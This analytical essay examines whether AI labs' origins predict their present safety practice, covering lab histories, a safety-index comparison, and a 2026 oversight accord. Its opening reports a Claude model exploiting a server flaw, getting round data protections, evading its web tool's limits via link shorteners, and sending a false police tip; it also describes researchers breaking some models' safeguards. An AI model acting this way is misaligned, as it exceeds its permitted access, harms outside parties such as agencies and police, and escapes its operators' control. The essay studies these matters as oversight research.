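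More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact."

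One of them was the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent a false tip to the police's website about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

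The delay matters more than the tip because it shows how much Anthropic was failing to monitor. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the records of recent evaluations, but said this search covered unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, which may be why the search missed it. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

According to these records, Anthropic investigates its failures in unusual detail and is willing to interrupt its work, but it had grown faster than its controls. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so it may be incomplete, although a company that wanted only to look careful would probably have left out the dismissed warnings.

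### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's answer

Jacob Coxon, who had spent a total of three years working on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, also quotes his charge that they are racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, but he did not call it fake.

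Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with much of this. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considered current models low-risk. His colleague Samuel Marks added that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were.

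Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, PBS reported. A week earlier, it had written that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Some of its founders were among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who had signed a letter in July asking the American government to support this, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei made a similar call. But Mowshowitz infers from the stock filing that Anthropic will not slow down much on its own. He counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development.

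Hubinger's answer is evidence that a founding concern has survived. A senior manager could speak publicly against his employer's interests weeks before a stock listing, and several colleagues joined in. Daniel Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on such talk at OpenAI. But Coxon was complaining about what the company does, and people can discuss a danger freely while doing work that increases it. Free discussion may even make the work easier to accept, if employees feel that a company so frank about the risk is the right one to take it.

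### DeepMind's early promises

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, has had longer to change. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Despite this early concern, DeepMind deferred forming a technical safety team until 2016, when Google already owned it.

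When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise that it would not use their technology for weapons or surveillance and that an ethics board would oversee the technology's use. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never announced the board's members. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

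The safety team did better than the board. In 2017 it worked with OpenAI and also published a set of simple test worlds for other researchers to study unsafe behaviour. The team had no power over Google's products, but at first DeepMind had hardly any products to stop. In 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that followed safety rules and cited its sources, but did not release it to the public. Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things.

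### The merger with Google Brain

Three months later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete with ChatGPT. This was a second sensitive period. The new Google DeepMind had a different purpose, thousands of staff from two labs with different habits, and responsibility for Gemini, Google's main AI model. In 2024 the lab, which had earlier kept a chatbot of its own unreleased, also took over the team that makes the Gemini app, one of the most widely used chatbots in the world.

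Hassabis led the merged lab and Legg stayed, so some continuity was likely. Google Brain had also done some safety work. Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic, worked there in 2016 when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda.

Google DeepMind's safety work grew after the merger. In early 2024 the company brought teams together in an AI safety and alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher. That May, eight months after Anthropic published its policy, Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. If a model neared one of these levels before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

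On 4 February 2025 Google revised the framework, adding that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later. Also on 4 February, Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google had written that list in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, but it overlapped with what DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together.

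The release pace changed too. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a model card for it, and defended the delay by calling the release experimental. Meanwhile, in April, Legg and his colleagues published a 145-page plan for making artificial general intelligence safe. In September the lab extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being corrected or shut down. It also began requiring safety reviews for some large internal deployments.

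DeepMind meets the hardest condition for imprinting better than Anthropic does, because its surroundings have changed twice. The founders' interest in the long-term danger of AI survived both the sale and the merger, but their restrictions on how Google could use the technology did not. The ethics board depended on Google's cooperation, while safety research needed only money and a few leaders who cared about it. Research is also the kind of safety work that interferes least with a product team's work.

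### Whether a changed promise means a changed culture

Both labs kept their safety staff, research and vocabulary but weakened their conditions for stopping. Anthropic began by holding back a finished model for months, but in 2026 it released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, along with its larger Fable models. It still restricts some models, such as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners and lacks the protections against hacking found in Anthropic's public models.

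A company's safety culture can persist after it drops a formal commitment. Anthropic's month-long freeze came after it had removed the pause from its policy, when no rule required a freeze. A company could also keep a strict promise for years simply because the promise was never seriously tested, as Anthropic's first one wasn't.

But employees also lost a rule they could cite. In 2024, an engineer who wanted to delay a model could point to a published commitment, and managers would have had to explain why it did not apply. In 2026, the same engineer would have to persuade colleagues without that rule, and they could answer that a rival was about to release something similar. The freeze is also a fairly easy case because Anthropic had commercial reasons to act. Flawed training environments make models less useful as well as less safe, and better security protects the company's most valuable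 property.

It is also possible that the labs' founding beliefs lasted and people misread them. If Anthropic's deepest founding belief was that a careful lab must stay at the frontier, then dropping its commitment to pause was consistent with that belief. Anthropic defends Version 3.0 on those grounds, arguing that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it paused alone. DeepMind's founders likewise joined Google partly for its computing power, and accepted Google's ownership in return. In both labs, the concern about safety and the drive to build came from the same people at the same time, and when the two conflicted, the concern about safety gave way.

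This reading is hard to disprove, because a belief in staying at the front can justify almost any release. A decision by Anthropic or Google DeepMind to hold back a market-ready model because of a danger its rivals were ignoring would count against it, if the lab kept holding the model back after a rival had launched.

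## Whether a lab's founding predicts its safety practice now

Anthropic had safety researchers from the start, while Meta's AI lab opened without a comparable team. If a lab's founding has lasting effects, labs that took safety seriously early should still be more careful than the rest. The table below compares the five labs already discussed with three others. DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, and Mistral is France's leading AI company. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

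| Lab | Founded | First dedicated safety staff | First published framework | Founder still leads | Safety index, July 2026 | Safeguard test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2016 | May 2024 | Yes | C (2.01) | Broke |
| Meta | 2013 (AI laboratory) | 2018, mainly for fairness | February 2025 | Yes (head of the company) | D+ (1.32) | Not tested |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Within about two years | December 2023 | Yes | C (2.28) | Held |
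| Anthropic | 2021 | 2021 | September 2023 | Yes | C+ (2.66) | Held |
| xAI | 2023 | By 2025 | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | F (0.65) | Broke |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Not known | None | Yes | F (0.47) | Not tested |
| Mistral | 2023 | Not known | No full framework | Yes | F (0.33) | Not tested |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | 2024, as the company's purpose | None | Yes | Not graded | Not tested |

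### What the two ratings measure

The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to each of nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade. On this scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic earned the highest grade, a C+.

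Some of the indicators measure a company's policy positions more than its conduct. One is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which a careful company could reasonably decline to do.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

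A company cannot improve its result on this test by writing a better policy, but the test covers only one kind of protection. A lab with weak safeguards could also catch up without changing its habits much, by copying the defences in FAR.AI's published minimum standard, all of which other developers already use.

### How little a handful of labs can prove

We can count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early, because their founders worried about AI risk from the start, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as late. All three early labs score higher in the index than all three late ones. There are 20 ways to choose the top three of six labs, so if founding made no difference and every ordering were equally likely, the early labs would take the top three places 5% of the time. If the reverse result would have been just as striking, the relevant figure is 10%.

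With six labs, the clearest possible result is for the three early labs to take the top three places, but this would often not happen even if founding mattered a great deal. For example, suppose the ranking were set by the order of the draw in a raffle, with three tickets for each early lab and one for each late lab. An early lab would finish ahead of any particular late lab 75% of the time, but the early labs would take all of the top three places only 25% of the time (9/12 × 6/9 × 3/6).

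The result also depends on how we group the labs. DeepMind had no technical safety team for its first six years, so by a strict definition it deferred safety. If we move it to the late group, the early labs still lead the index. The move matters more for FAR.AI's test, where the early group had mixed results with DeepMind included. After the move, both early labs held and both late ones broke, a split that would happen by chance one time in six. Anyone who has already seen the ratings can choose the grouping that best fits them.

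The pattern looks stronger across all nine companies in the index, where the three early labs took the top three places. That would happen by chance 1 time in 84. But the grades may reflect a lab's age or its willingness to answer questions as much as its founders' concern about safety. The three labs that started in 2023 took the bottom three places, which is just as unlikely, and the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 126.

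The labs are not independent cases either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, whose early safety researchers worked with DeepMind's. The two lowest-scoring labs, DeepSeek and Mistral, may have low grades partly because they release model weights, which lets users remove safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with open weights also did worst in a newer comparison of how AI agents behave.

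Among the labs in the table, the date of the first framework matches the grades best. Anthropic published first and scored highest, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, then the two labs without a full framework. The match is partly circular because the index grades frameworks, but the order stays the same if we average the letter grades for the other five areas. Two Chinese companies outside the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no published framework but scored higher than xAI. The institute attributes this largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek works under the same regulation but scored lower than xAI, so regulation alone does not explain the grades.

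Some rankings also changed too quickly for founding conditions to be the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the index's previous edition. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, so missing information may account for part of its fall.

### What published documents leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the method behind its index "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Companies choose what to disclose, and the institute has to assume their official reports are true. A lab that writes well about safety can therefore score higher than one that does the same work and publishes little. Safe Superintelligence would be a useful test of this, but the index mainly covers companies that have released highly capable models.

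OpenAI led the index in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of tests. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a later New York Times report that, according to emails the newspaper saw, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. A list of a company's tests doesn't show whether its staff had time to run them properly.

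Interviews can reveal practices that companies do not disclose. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, as saying that the lab once barred all staff from speaking publicly about possible human extinction. Maini was speaking to Palisade Research, an advocacy group that interviewed twelve current and former lab employees. People who agree to such interviews are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot establish what most employees think.

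Herbst also tried to measure attitudes by counting pronouns. Four safety researchers called AI "they" instead of "it" about 40% of the time in earlier interviews and 70% of the time in September 2026. Altman and Amodei said "it" about 95% of the time in their 2026 interviews. This may mean that researchers and chief executives think about AI differently, but Palisade had asked the researchers directly about extinction, which could have affected their language. Pronoun counts also don't show who can stop a release.

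The index is more informative about formal authority. The institute found that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached safety limit to a release decision. The labs with the best grades may have more safety staff and better tests without giving those staff the authority to stop a launch.

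### Competition

Labs' origins should matter little if competition determines how they behave. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI was improving faster than safety research. 吕 reports that he warned of an extreme case in which autonomous systems take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed an American standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator, and wanted independent experts to test models for dangers such as deception and assisting cyberattacks, but he did not propose stopping research.

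Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported him, though Hassabis said the details needed more discussion. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were sceptical. The supporters included leaders of the three early labs but also Musk, whose lab had added most of its safety procedures late, so a lab's origins do not neatly predict who backed the call.

OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The labs kept releasing models that autumn, although OpenAI shelved one version of Astra after it failed safety tests.

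A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. If two rivals both pause, each keeps its market position and gains time for safety work, but a lab that pauses alone may lose customers while its rival may still build the dangerous system. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that labs had earlier supported a pause only if several companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms, and no company had promised to stop first.

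The labs also face large financial pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The labs need profits to justify that spending. Support for common rules could also be self-interested, because expensive safety requirements would make it harder for small companies to compete. The September statements alone do not show how willing the leaders were to slow down.

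The history of safety pledges is better evidence for the influence of competition, since it concerns what labs did. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some cited competitors. The four include three early labs and one late one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes these changes as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments had not yet replaced.

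Competition does not explain the other large differences between the labs. Anthropic and xAI sell similar products in the same market, yet their scores are 2.66 and 0.65, and only one of them had safeguards that held in FAR.AI's test. Competition may determine how fast labs release models, while founders, staff and earlier choices affect how much testing and protection they fit in.

### Legal form

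Herbst argues that the labs are racing mainly because they fear each other, and that the reason they cannot stop "is written into how each one was founded".

OpenAI's charter shows how a founding promise could remain in force for years without ever requiring anything. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI and to help it instead, but OpenAI itself decides whether any rival meets those conditions. Leaders who distrust their rivals are unlikely to conclude that one qualifies.

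OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause, which is hard to explain by legal form alone because their legal forms are very different. A weaker promise does not forbid a lab from pausing, and the legal duties of OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors would let both boards defend a delay.

A lab's owners can rewrite its founding documents, as OpenAI did in 2019 and 2025. Legal form probably affects who wins a dispute over a release more than it affects whether anyone raises the dispute.

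### Leaders who have not changed

None of the eight labs in the table has permanently replaced a founder with a non-founder as chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Altman for five days in 2023. At Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever took over in 2025 when his co-founder Daniel Gross left. Meta's AI laboratory has had several heads, but Zuckerberg has led the company throughout. The table therefore cannot distinguish the lasting effect of a lab's founding from the effect of its founder's current opinions.

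### Six new safety teams

A test already under way could help separate these explanations. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess the controls independently. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

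The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

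The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that he announced no means of enforcing it. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the government's AI task force had told labs to disclose incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". That adds some pressure, but none of the commitments with set dates gives a safety team the right to halt a release. American banks that had to appoint chief risk officers did not become measurably safer, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began without real penalties.

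Still, the accord asks companies with different histories to create similar teams at the same time. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Where the teams should gain authority | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | At labs whose founders took safety seriously, with lasting resistance elsewhere | Teams at Meta and SpaceX quickly gain and keep the power to delay releases |
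| Path dependence | Where release routines are new or managers have recently rebuilt them | Old and complicated routines change as easily as new ones |
| Competition | Nowhere for long, unless rivals face the same delay | A team delays an important model while rivals launch theirs |
| Legal form | Where directors have a duty to act on safety and the power to do so | Teams under strong boards have no more influence than teams elsewhere |
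| Founder's opinion | Wherever the current leader supports the team | Staff keep working around a team that the leader has supported for years |

Several of these explanations predict that Anthropic's team will have more authority than SpaceX's, so this result would not show which explanation is right. Google DeepMind is more informative, because its founders cared about safety early but Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure, controls it. If its team gains authority, imprinting will look like a more plausible explanation than legal form. Meta would be a good test of imprinting against the founder's opinion if Zuckerberg firmly supported its new team.

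Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already employ people who do much of this work, and could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group. Researchers will therefore also need to compare each team's budget, access to models and power over releases with what the lab had before the accord.

A year of launches may not be enough to judge the teams by their decisions alone. Suppose a team has real authority and good reason to change one launch in ten. The chance that it changes none of the next 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Researchers would need to read the team's written objections as well as count delays.
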